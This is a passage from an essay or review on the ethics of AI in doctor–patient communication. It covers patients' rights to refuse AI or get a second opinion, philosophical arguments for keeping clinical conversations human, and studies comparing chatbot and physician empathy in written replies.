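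The proposal would require a lot of effort from people who are ill. Salloch and Eriksen reply that patients would not become liable for bad outcomes, since inviting someone to give and respond to reasons is different from blaming her, but this does not address the effort. A man with sepsis can't question a risk score, though a relative might do so for him. Salloch and Eriksen also favour committees on which patients' representatives help decide whether and how a hospital uses a system. Such a committee could decide in advance what goal a ranking should serve, but it could not know what this man would want.

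Other patients could take part but would rather not. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) reports on five focus groups in which 30 people aged 65 or over from in and around Ulm, Germany, discussed a planned system that would assess older surgical patients and recommend care. Three attitudes emerged, and participants' technical knowledge made no major difference.

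| | Passive and trusting | Proactive | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in a doctor who uses AI | Complete | Only if someone explains the system and involves the patient | None, because of AI's errors and past misdiagnoses |
| Say in whether to use AI | None | A right to demand it | A right to reject it |
| Part in the process | None | Enter their own data | See the results displayed and discuss them with the doctor |
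| Explanation of AI's suggestions | Unnecessary | Very important | Doubtful that AI can be explained |
| Other rights | Not to know | Access to the system to add missing data | To review the results |

Some of the participants volunteered through mailing lists for older people interested in education, and they were all imagining a hospital stay. People in pain on a ward may want something different. The participants themselves expected that serious illness would make them more receptive to a hopeful recommendation from AI, even against their doctor's doubts. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want doctors to respect patients' testimony, but the participants regarded older patients as an uncertain source of data, because these patients might forget things, cheat or make mistakes in the stress of a hospital.

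No single role for patients would suit all three groups. A patient who tells her doctor to decide still exercises some control, because she has chosen who decides. But the doctor needs to know what matters to her before accepting, and should ask again if her condition changes.

### Whether a patient may refuse AI

Some philosophers defend the sceptical participants' right to reject AI. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients may insist that a physician alone diagnose them and plan their treatment, although the physician may still use equipment that contains AI. They based this on the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable concerns about AI's effects on society.

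Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, consider the concern about society the best justification for the right. On this view, the right protects patients as citizens. A woman who fears that hospitals will come to depend on a few technology companies may refuse the software's diagnosis for that reason, even if it would be more accurate than her doctor's. Her concern must meet standards of rationality, and she must be able to defend it to other citizens in public debate.

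Critics reply that doctors would then have to judge patients' ideologies or religions, and that respect for autonomy and pluralism is a better basis for the right to refuse AI. They would also limit the right where a refusal would make a doctor cause unnecessary harm, cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care. The last limit could become severe if most hospitals came to rely on AI, because an hour spent diagnosing one patient without it would take time from several others.

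Omeljančiuk and colleagues reject a patient's right to veto a doctor's use of AI, because they think informed consent covers the treatment and not the doctor's tools. A patient can refuse surgery, for example, but she can't normally tell the surgeon which reference books to consult. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also expect doctors to use tools of proven accuracy, so a veto could force a doctor to choose between the patient's wishes and professional standards.

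The comparison with a reference book works for software that estimates the risk of a stroke from an existing record. It works less well for software that ranks treatments by a goal the patient rejects, because that ranking takes over part of a choice that belongs to the patient. It fails for autonomous clinical AI, because no doctor has used the tool to reach a judgement. The clinician's claim to choose the tools is therefore strong only when the clinician, rather than the software, makes the decision.

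Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...*, notes that neither traditional patient rights nor the EU's AI Act includes a right to avoid automated medical decisions. The GDPR does give people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing. The word "solely" limits the right's use in medicine, since most clinical AI leaves the final decision to a doctor, at least formally.

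A right to refuse would not have helped Amirault much. Even if she could have made the hospital ignore her Narx Score, the staff would still have had her dispensing record and feared the licensing board.

### Disclosure, consent and second opinions

Each position requires doctors to tell patients about AI, but at different times and for different reasons. If patients may refuse AI, they must learn about it before anyone uses it, and the hospital must have an alternative to offer. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want doctors to explain the system's purpose, benefits, risks and limitations so that patients can ask questions and share in the decision. Telling patients about the AI while discussing the recommendation could be enough for that, and they would consent to the treatment without separately consenting to the software.

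*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) questions what it calls the "disclosure thesis", the common view that doctors must disclose their use of such systems. Disclosure can be useless. A line about AI on an admission form gives the patient nothing to act on, and a hospital might later cite it as evidence that she accepted the risk. Telling the 79-year-old woman that the software treats a bleed and a stroke as equally bad would help her far more than telling her that her doctor uses AI.

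Ploug and Holm themselves came to doubt that consent and refusal protect patients well. Neither corrects an inaccurate or biased system. A patient who refuses also loses whatever benefit the system offers, and as that benefit grows, more patients will agree out of habit. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to provide. The opinion could come from a doctor or perhaps from another independent AI system. Kempt and Nagel, by contrast, would send a dispute between doctor and software to a second doctor.

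This right conflicts much less with the clinician's authority, since the first doctor keeps her tools. Its value depends on how independent the second opinion is. The Ulm participants worried that patients could lose real second opinions if different doctors used the same software and reached the same conclusion. A second risk score calculated from the same dispensing record would also have counted the drugs for the pet. If the patient objects to the goal of a ranking, a second system with the same goal won't help her.

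Holm (2024) added a right to contest AI's output effectively, in slides for a talk in Basel. To do this, patients need to know what data the system used, how well it performs, how it may be biased and who is responsible for the decision. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a commentary led by Ploug that also calls for a right to an explanation.

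NarxCare offers much less than this. Patients can't open it, although they can request the underlying data from the state's administrator and ask for corrections. A correction would remove the pet's drugs, but it would not let a patient explain why she needed four pharmacies or challenge how much they count toward her score.

Some errors can't be detected from a single patient's case, however many rights she has. Ploug and Holm cite an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A Black patient it passed over could not have seen the bias from her own case, because detecting it required comparing thousands of records. Patients' rights can therefore supplement the outside checks in the blood-thinner specification but can't replace them.

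## Arguments for keeping the conversation human

Patients' rights and outside checks can help keep a medical decision under human control, but they don't settle whether a human must also conduct the conversation that leads to it. Doctors who ask for human control often have only the decision in mind. *Physicians' ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kahraman, Aktas and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 25 doctors in Turkey, is subtitled "The final decision should rest with a human". A hospital could agree with that and still leave most of the conversation to a chatbot.

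Four arguments oppose this. They appeal to judgement, to understanding, to trust, and to dignity and empathy. Each could support a weaker or a stronger conclusion:

- A human must be available on request. Software may talk to patients, but anyone who wants to discuss the matter with a clinician can do so.
- A human must be the default. A clinician conducts the conversation unless the patient chooses software.
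- AI must be kept out. No software takes part in the conversation, even if the patient would prefer it, though software may still read scans or estimate risks beforehand.

A man of 71 has advanced cancer. Without more chemotherapy he will probably live about two months. Another course would probably give him two more, but he would feel ill for much of that time. His first grandchild is due in ten weeks.

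### Judgement: what should be done for this patient

In a 1979 essay, the American physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. For the man with cancer, a scan and a biopsy have answered the first, and trials of chemotherapy largely answer the second. The third depends on whether he would rather try to live to meet his grandchild or spend a shorter time in comfort at home. Klein explains in *Clinical Experts as Moral Agents* (2006) that what a patient wants from medicine also shapes the answers to the first two questions. For example, another scan may have no purpose if the man has decided against further treatment.

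In *The Moral Foundations of the Patient–Physician Relationship*, Pellegrino bases doctors' duties on what he calls the internal morality of medicine. These duties arise from the nature of medicine itself rather than from applying a general theory, such as Kant's or Mill's, to doctors. They have three sources. The first is illness, which makes people anxious, less free and dependent on someone who knows more than they do. The second is the doctor's offer of help. When she asks "How can I help?", she implicitly promises to use her knowledge for the patient's good, and she may not abandon him until another doctor has taken over. The third is the act of healing, which requires a decision that is both technically correct and good for this patient.

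Pellegrino distinguishes four levels of a patient's good. The lowest is the medical good, such as slowing a tumour. The three above it are the patient's own view of which burdens are worth bearing, their good as a human being with dignity and the freedom to plan their life, and their spiritual good. Chemotherapy could serve the medical good of the man with cancer while damaging the other three.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues apply this account to AI. Their argument has four premises:

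1. A medical decision has to settle what should be done for this patient.
2. The answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances, which emerge in dialogue.
3. Only a moral agent can give the answer, meaning someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and takes responsibility.
4. No AI system is a moral agent.

They conclude that a clinician must answer the question in dialogue with the patient.

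One objection is that the patient is a moral agent too. Pellegrino himself holds that only the patient can define the good as he perceives it. If the man is sure that he wants to meet his grandchild, software could give him the odds and he could decide for himself. One reply, drawn from Pellegrino's description of illness, is that a sick person is frightened and suggestible, and may need to think the decision through with someone who has promised to act for his good. This is true of many patients, but a man who has lived with cancer for years may have already thought it through, perhaps with his wife or a chaplain, who are moral agents but not clinicians.

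Language models raise another difficulty because they can ask patients about their values. A chatbot could ask the man what he most hopes to do in the coming months and notice that the baby is due after he is likely to die. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that such a system only mimics rational thought. They say it lacks moral sensitivity, the uncodified human ability to see what matters morally in a situation, such as when to suspend a standard protocol to protect a patient's dignity. They think more data could not supply this. But researchers can test whether a model notices such things, and if it reliably does, the man benefits whether or not the model is only mimicking thought.

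Better answers would not remove a model's inability to take responsibility. But this inability, like the responsibility gap, mainly supports human control over the decision. The oncologist could read the man's exchange with the chatbot, check with him that it is accurate, and then make the recommendation and answer for it. She would have to talk to him, though perhaps only briefly.

Pellegrino thought that the goal of healing binds the three questions together, so that nobody can properly study one without the others. Klein doubts this and asks how the goals of medicine could affect the way a doctor calculates a probability. If they don't affect it, software could explain to the man what is wrong and what can be done, and a doctor could join him to discuss what should be done. This division may be hard to maintain, because a patient hearing how long he has to live will already be thinking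 about what to do.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues admit that comparing a flawless clinician with a flawed machine would be naïve, since doctors get tired, forget things and settle on a diagnosis too early. They argue that these weaknesses persist when doctors use AI and turn into a tendency to rely on it too much. Doctors therefore have a duty to consult an accurate tool, but no duty to defer to it. This argument concerns doctors who use software, so it gives no reason to think that a patient would do worse talking to software than to a tired doctor.

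### Understanding: a meeting of two outlooks

A second argument comes from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that everyone understands the world from a standpoint, or "horizon", shaped by history and experience. People reach an understanding when their horizons merge. Fredrik Svenaeus applied this idea to medicine, which he defined as an "interpretive meeting" between a clinician and a patient, aimed at healing the patient.

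Shannon (2026), in *Interpretation and the art of care*, quotes Kay Toombs, who had multiple sclerosis and often felt that she and her doctors were "talking at cross purposes". They saw illness as a process in the body, while she experienced it as a loss of control over her life. She did not think they were inattentive or insensitive.

In *Clouds on the horizon* (2025), Kara draws on Gadamer and Svenaeus to argue that patients bring to the consultation both a malfunctioning body and an "unhomelike" experience of illness, in which their familiar world no longer feels like their own. A wise decision requires interpreting the clinical facts in light of that world. To do this, doctor and patient must reach a shared understanding, which depends on compassion, trust and empathy on both sides. Kara concludes that this part of medicine is unsuitable for computers and that they cannot make final decisions.

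So far the argument resembles the one from judgement, but Kara extends it to conversations in which the doctor is still present. Users who fall into automation bias, which Kara calls the control problem, let the system take their place in the dialogue. Suppose the oncologist tells the man that the software recommends another course of chemotherapy. He mentions the baby, and she repeats the recommendation. They may talk for twenty minutes, but she has formed no view of her own with which to answer his. Kara wants designers to build decision support systems that avoid this problem, and would limit the use of systems where designers can't do so.

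If Kara is right, requiring a human to conduct the conversation is not enough to protect it, because the oncologist would comply with the rule and contribute nothing. This danger is real, since many doctors in trials where software gave wrong advice followed it even though they were free to ignore it.

Funer (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Deception of Certainty*, starting from the doctor's duty to give reasons. Medical statistics describe groups, and a doctor has to judge what they mean for one person. In 2021, for example, many people had heard that some Covid vaccines had very rare but sometimes fatal side effects. Some wanted only the probabilities from their doctor, but others wanted to know how researchers had arrived at the figures and what they meant in their own case. Funer argues that a doctor may legitimately recommend something only if the patient could ask for her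 reasons and assess them, even if he never does. A doctor who passes on an AI system's opaque recommendation can meet this condition only by pointing to the system's track record.

Kara's argument is strongest against blind acceptance. A doctor who has checked how well the software predicts survival, and defers to it only on that point, is still part of the dialogue, because she can ask her patient what he would do with two more months.

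It is less certain that a merging of horizons needs compassion on both sides. Shannon notes that Gadamer found this kind of understanding in people's encounters with art and history as well as with each other. A novel has no compassion, yet it may help a reader understand her own life. The man with cancer might likewise work out what he wants by answering a chatbot's questions.

A defender of Kara could reply that a novel stays the same whoever reads it, while in a consultation both people's outlooks must be able to change. The man may learn that "two months" is an average and that some patients live much longer. The oncologist may learn about the baby and change her advice. But a language model will also change its advice once he mentions the baby. Philosophers can dispute whether the model's outlook has changed, but what matters for the choice of treatment is whether the advice now suits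 him. The argument therefore needs a further claim, either that conversations between people lead to better decisions, which researchers could test, or that being understood by another person is valuable in itself.

### Trust: someone who can owe the patient something

Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* starts with two cases that distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves her house at nine every Monday, and he relies on her to do so again, but he doesn't trust her. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, both relies on and trusts Dr Smith, his GP for 15 years, to help when the pain gets worse.

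Philosophers explain the difference in several ways. Russell Hardin thinks that a person I trust takes my interests into account because they are mine. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust is reliance on someone's goodwill. Others say that I rely on people when I predict what they will do, and trust them when I judge that they ought to do it. Hatherley uses these accounts to argue as follows:

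1. A sick patient is vulnerable and has to entrust himself to someone.
2. He can do this only with someone who is able to have goodwill towards him or to be under an obligation to him.
3. AI has no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for letting him down.
4. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatment, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will end up relying on software.

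Hatherley concludes that relationships in medicine could become shallow. On this view, trusting an AI system is like trusting the sun to rise. Losing deeper relationships would matter in itself. It would also have practical effects, because patients who trust their doctor are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment.

One of the three objections Mainz (2023) makes in *Medical AI* is that some accounts of trust do cover machines. Mark Coeckelbergh, for instance, holds that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means believing that it will do what it is supposed to do. A more damaging objection is that it may not matter whether patients can trust AI. Mainz compares criticising AI for being untrustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. On this view, patients mostly care about whether AI is accurate and consistent.

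Mainz also denies that trust by itself creates obligations. In Mainz's example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion from his daughter that would save his life. He trusts his doctor not to tell his atheist wife that the transfusion was possible. Mainz thinks it implausible that the doctor has a moral duty to keep silent. Many doctors would disagree, since they regard confidentiality as both a moral and a legal duty. But a simpler case supports the general point. A patient who arrives unconscious trusts nobody, and the doctor owes him the same care as anyone else.

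Pellegrino finds a better source for the obligation in the doctor's promise to help. This repairs the argument from trust, because software can't bind itself by a promise. It also leaves the argument open to criticism, since a hospital can make such a promise.

Hatherley explicitly leaves trust in institutions aside. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2022), in *Before and beyond trust*, focus on institutions. They think that efforts to make the public trust medical AI are ineffective at best and possibly dangerous, because trust can leave people exposed. They want governments to make it safe to rely on AI through strong laws and regulation, and they hope that deserved trust might follow. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's related proposal that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion to answer medical questions. Nickel's account is reductive, so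 trust in the software can amount to trust in the people responsible for it. On either view, the man with cancer could reasonably rely on a chatbot if the hospital has tested it, must answer for its errors and faces penalties for hiding them.

This is a good reply about safety, but it doesn't replace the goodwill that Baier and Jones describe. Patients can rely on a hospital that behaves well because it fears penalties, even if it doesn't care about them. Some patients will not miss that goodwill, but others will, particularly when treatment has failed and they want to know that their doctor will not lose interest in them.

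Even for those patients, the argument doesn't require a human to conduct every conversation. Brendan could ask a chatbot about side effects at midnight and still trust Dr Smith, who recommended it and will see him on Thursday. He needs a particular person who has agreed to look after him and whom he can reach. But he came to trust Dr Smith over 15 years of appointments, and he would hardly know her if software had conducted nearly all of them.

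### Dignity and empathy: someone who can be moved

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that responsibility begins when one person faces another, whose vulnerable face makes a demand that nobody can rightly refuse. Omeljančiuk and colleagues infer that suffering requires a response from someone who can perceive it as a call. Software can process the signs of pain but can't perceive the call. Delegating the response to software could therefore be a form of negligence that violates the patient's dignity, because it leaves the patient no one to entrust with their vulnerability.

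Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, give a more detailed argument. Empathic AI, they claim, is "impossible, immoral, or both". They distinguish emotional empathy, in which one person resonates with another's feelings, from cognitive empathy, which is the ability to recognise what someone feels. Their premises are roughly these:

1. Patients who suffer need clinical empathy, in which a clinician's own emotions guide her in imagining what this moment is like for this patient.
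2. She can do this only by resonating with the patient's feelings as they change.
3. AI may become good at recognising feelings, but it can't resonate with them.
4. Simulated empathy misleads patients, because it provokes a response in them that evolved for dealing with other living beings.

Montemayor and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that empathy improves care in three ways. Patients often only hint at information, for example by saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", until they sense that the doctor grasps its importance. About half of all medical recommendations go unfollowed, and the best predictor of whether patients follow them is trust, which depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when a patient describes something worrying. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis also coped better and sought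 treatment more actively.

All these findings concern what patients perceive. If a patient talks more freely because the doctor seems attuned to him, he might also talk freely to software that seems attuned. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, setting aside whether AI can have empathy. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard and cared for. They also cite evidence that people often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worry less about being judged. This counts against the idea that only a human who resonates with the patient can draw out the full story.

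Inzlicht and colleagues add that AI seems to lack some faults of human empathy. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers, favour their own group and may treat others unfairly to help the person they feel for. ChatGPT showed none of these faults when the researchers tested it informally. That is weak evidence about how it would treat a particular patient, but the human faults are well documented, and doctors surely share them.

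Montemayor and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that a working substitute for empathy, which they call "empathy*", might be empathic enough. They accept that robotic pets have reduced loneliness in people with mild to moderate dementia. But they argue that software has no intention to help anyone, so it can care for patients only by accident, which would leave vulnerable people depending on luck. This seems wrong, because if developers design a system to respond well to distress and test that it does, its good responses are not luck. A smoke alarm has no intention to help anyone either, but it doesn't sound by accident when there is smoke.

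Their point about deception is stronger. A man who reads "I'm so sorry" on a screen may believe that someone is sorry. Inzlicht and colleagues agree that it is dishonest and manipulative to use empathic AI without telling people what it is. Once he knows, the words may no longer comfort him. Inzlicht and colleagues think they could still comfort him without deceiving him, since viewers become engaged with television characters they know are fictional. However, viewers don't depend on those characters for help, as a patient depends on whoever is treating him.

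People may also feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, which software does not do. Inzlicht and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, along with several risks. Patients who get used to tireless sympathy may start to find ordinary people cold. Software that validates everything may encourage people to harm themselves or others. People who leave sympathizing to AI may lose some of their own capacity for it, as drivers who always follow a satnav may forget how to find their way.

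How much patients need someone who really feels for them depends on the situation. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which only has to help, with psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness. In those settings, feeling truly cared for is associated with better health, and many believe it is essential. By the same reasoning, patients need real empathy much more when they are told that their cancer has spread than when they are reminded to take their tablets.

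The argument from Levinas rests on what other people owe the man, not on such benefits. A hospital that left him to die with only a chatbot for company might therefore fail him even if he felt well looked after, which explains why many people find that prospect disturbing. But the argument doesn't imply that someone must talk to him against his wishes. If he prefers to discuss his fears with software because he can't bear to see anyone's pity, a nurse who respects his wish and looks in from time to time has responded to him.

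Critics also question whether moral standing should depend on inner feelings. John-Stewart Gordon and David Gunkel propose that it depends on relationships, which might include ones with machines. Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer that the relevant relationship in medicine is the face-to-face encounter, and that AI cannot enter it. This answer comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the dispute is about whether AI can take part in that relationship.

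### Short consultations and saved time

All four arguments describe a doctor who has time, listens and cares. A real patient may get a few minutes with a doctor he has never met, who looks at a screen while the patient talks. He has to choose between the doctors and the software available to him, and he can use the software for as long as he wants.

The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* accepts much of this and argues that AI appears more empathic because the way health services treat their staff prevents doctors from behaving like human beings. Its remedy is less paperwork, adequate consultation time and action against burnout. This may well be right, but it helps only patients whose health service acts on it, and someone with an appointment tomorrow will still see a rushed doctor.

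Lantos recalls in *Empathy in the Age of AI* that thoughtful doctors expected AI to give them time to be more humane by taking over documentation, billing and data entry. The cardiologist Eric Topol expressed a similar hope in the title of his 2019 book, *Deep Medicine: How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Healthcare Human Again*. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also hope that AI will return time and attention to patients.

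In a 2020 article, *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?*, Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley thought that the economics of health care would push hospitals to use the time AI saved to treat more patients, and that AI was more likely to weaken relationships between doctors and patients than to restore them. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* similarly describes doctors under constant institutional pressure to do more in less time.

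Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each, and software that writes her notes saves three minutes per patient. The clinic can use the hour she gains to give each patient three more minutes of conversation, or to book five more patients at 12 minutes each. Booking more patients brings in more money wherever insurers pay per visit. It is not always the wrong choice, because the extra patients might otherwise wait for weeks.

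Sparrow and Hatherley's doubt is about incentives, so it applies less to a clinic whose contract sets a minimum consultation length. Without such a rule, giving the paperwork to AI will not protect the conversation. The incentives may also undermine a right to speak to a human on request. If a chatbot costs almost nothing per conversation and a doctor costs a great deal, a hospital can save money by making the doctor hard to reach. That right does little for the man with cancer if he must wait six weeks to see a doctor.

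### Arguments that may expire

Some of these arguments depend on what AI can't yet do. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that clinicians are "presently" better placed to tell what is clinically right from what is statistically probable, and that AI systems are not "yet" able to recognise moral rules and act on them. Such claims can become false. The belief that machines would never seem empathic, common until a few years ago, already looks mistaken.

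Claims about what AI is hold up better as AI improves than claims about how well it performs. A chatbot that asks perfect questions still can't owe the patient anything, and it probably feels nothing when he cries. Even these claims could fail for a different kind of AI. Mainz considers trust irrelevant to current systems but allows that it would be reasonable to ask whether people could trust a highly developed conscious AI.

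Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI faces an obstacle in principle to empathy, which no advance in design or computing power could remove, because empathy rests on biological experience. But they also say that an empathiser doesn't need any particular inner feeling, since her attention is on the other person. Their argument then depends largely on whether AI can have attention, motives and agency of its own, and the existence of AI agents makes that harder to rule out in principle. If they instead made biology part of the definition of empathy, no future system could refute them, but they would have to explain why a patient should care whether his carer is biological.

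### What each conclusion requires

None of the four arguments leads straight to a rule. Each needs further premises, and stronger conclusions need stronger ones.

| Argument | A human on request | A human by default | AI kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Some patients need a responsible person to help them decide what should be done | Many of them would not think to ask for one | Software distorts the decision even when a clinician takes responsibility for it |
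| Understanding | Some patients can't reach a good decision with software alone | Conversation with a clinician usually leads to better decisions, even in ordinary consultations | Nobody can design or train away over-reliance |
| Trust | Patients need to be able to reach someone who has promised to look after them | Such relationships form only through regular conversation | Any use of software in the conversation destroys trust in the doctor as well |
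| Dignity and empathy | Some suffering patients need someone who can be moved by it | Distressed patients seldom ask, and feeling heard by software is not enough for them | Simulated empathy wrongs patients who know what it is and want it |

The argument for giving patients a human on request assumes only that some of them have good reason to want one. Someone who shares the hopes of Inzlicht and colleagues for empathic AI could accept that premise, because it doesn't require AI to be worse than doctors on average. Hospitals would have to tell patients when they are talking to software, and provide a clinician who knows the case and has time to discuss it.

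Making human conversation the default needs a stronger justification than letting patients request it, because a default slows down patients who would be content with software and uses time that others need. The best justification is Pellegrino's observation that illness makes people dependent and suggestible. A frightened patient tends to accept whatever the hospital offers, so a right to request a human may fail him when he most needs it. Doctors also need the practice. The Hastings Center argues that moral reasoning develops through difficult conversations, such as those with a patient who asks whether more treatment is worth enduring. If chatbots took over most of these conversations, doctors might no longer be good at them when patients did ask for a human.

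These reasons are strong for serious news and for choices that depend on the patient's values, but weak for questions about parking, fasting before a blood test or how to store insulin. A sensible default would therefore depend on the kind of conversation. The oncologist, for example, would herself discuss the chemotherapy with the man, and a chatbot could answer his questions about nausea afterwards.

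The four arguments don't by themselves justify keeping AI out of the conversation altogether. Telling patients that they are talking to software answers much of the charge of deception. Over-reliance is a reason to withdraw only the systems that cause it, which is all that Kara proposes. Dignity is an awkward basis for a ban because Pellegrino derives respect for patients' decisions from it, and some patients will decide to talk to software. A general ban would also apply when the man with cancer is awake and frightened at three in the morning and no clinician is free to talk to him. A narrower ban is easier to defend, for instance on chatbots that pose as people or that exploit patients' attachment to sell them treatment.

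## What happens when AI takes part in the conversation

A ban on chatbots that pose as people would not affect most of the AI now used in communication between doctors and patients. This AI drafts replies for doctors to send, interviews patients before appointments and writes notes of consultations. Studies of these tools help show how much of the conversation doctors can hand over without losing control of the decision.

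### Empathy in written replies

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that volunteer doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a July 2026 review. They found 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

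Most later studies had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and clinicians did better in the other two, both about skin disease. The chatbots' pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The pooled studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now far out of date, and current models may well write better.

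But 14 of the 15 studies measured empathy with untested methods, often a single question, and four took their material from Reddit. Many of the raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. Length may explain part of the chatbots' advantage. In one study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathetic than the clinicians', but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. That study used only ten questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

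A rating of tone can miss whether a reply addresses the cause of a patient's fear, as in an exchange reprinted in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025). A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that people who don't have it treated in infancy live to 35 on average. A doctor on a forum explained that the figure came from people who were never treated, and that an average does not predict what will happen to one person. ChatGPT's answer was gentler but did not address the figure that had caused the fear. It acknowledged the anxiety, described the condition and recommended a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist, which was already under way.

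These studies show that readers perceive care in a chatbot's wording, but they can't show whether patients would tell a chatbot more, follow its advice or still trust it after a mistake, the benefits Montemayor and colleagues expect from a doctor's empathy. Each rater judged isolated replies, and the doctors on the forum had never met the people they were answering. Patients might still want to hear from their own doctor, even if that doctor wrote just as curtly.

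Chatbots also don't clearly outperform doctors in every kind of writing. In an August 2026 study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care written by doctors, by AI, and by doctors revising an AI draft. For empathy, an estimated 85% of ratings for the revised drafts were four or higher, compared with about 43% for doctors alone and 42% for AI alone. This suggests that the oncologist treating the man with advanced cancer might explain his choices better by revising an AI draft. It doesn't show how the man would feel if a letter replaced the meeting.

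### When people know who wrote the reply

Ruben and colleagues also separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. They asked 1,454 American adults to imagine that they had posted one of 65 questions from the 2023 study. Each person read one reply, written by ChatGPT or a doctor. The researchers told some people the true author and others the wrong one. The table shows average ratings for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

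| Actual author | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's wording raised satisfaction ratings by about one point, and believing that a doctor was the author raised them by about 0.3 points. Trust and quality ratings followed the same pattern. Readers were therefore most satisfied with ChatGPT's words under a doctor's name, which deceived them about who wrote the words.

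The researchers excluded people who misremembered the supposed author. Among those who remained, about twice as many believed the author was a doctor as believed it was a chatbot, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. But other experiments have found the same effect. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies of emotional support, with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI-written replies seemed more empathetic when people thought a human had written them.

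Readers may rate medical advice lower when they believe AI was involved, even if a doctor was involved too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice less empathetic and less reliable when it was labeled as coming from AI, or from a human working with AI, than when it was labeled as coming from a human alone. The two AI labels lowered ratings equally, by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. The label made no difference to how easily readers understood the advice.

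Even AI that does only office work can affect how people see a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Those told that the physician used AI for administration rated the physician's empathy at 3.80 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.00 among those told nothing about AI. They were also less willing to make an appointment. A patient who already knows the doctor might not react this way.

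When people are free to choose, many want a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, published in January 2026, notes that earlier experiments had mostly assigned people to a human or an AI instead of letting them pick. Its finding fits the argument that being understood by another person has value in itself, though people may also choose humans out of habit. However, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people who knew the true source felt equally heard by AI and by humans, so honest labelling reduced the chatbot's advantage but did not make it do worse than the humans.

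### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and doctors often answer in the evening, after clinic. Several large health systems now use software that drafts the answer. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. This puts a human in the loop for every message, but how well that works as a safeguard depends on how clinicians treat the drafts.

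In the early trials, clinicians mostly ignored the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one large American trial and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined the physicians, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 919 messages from 100 clinicians. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of all the messages sent contained more than a tenth of the suggested text.

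An example from the Dutch study shows what a doctor can add. A patient who had just had norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take three weeks. The clinician saw that the sample was for an inflammation test, recommended waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. The clinician also began with a few words of sympathy, which the draft lacked.

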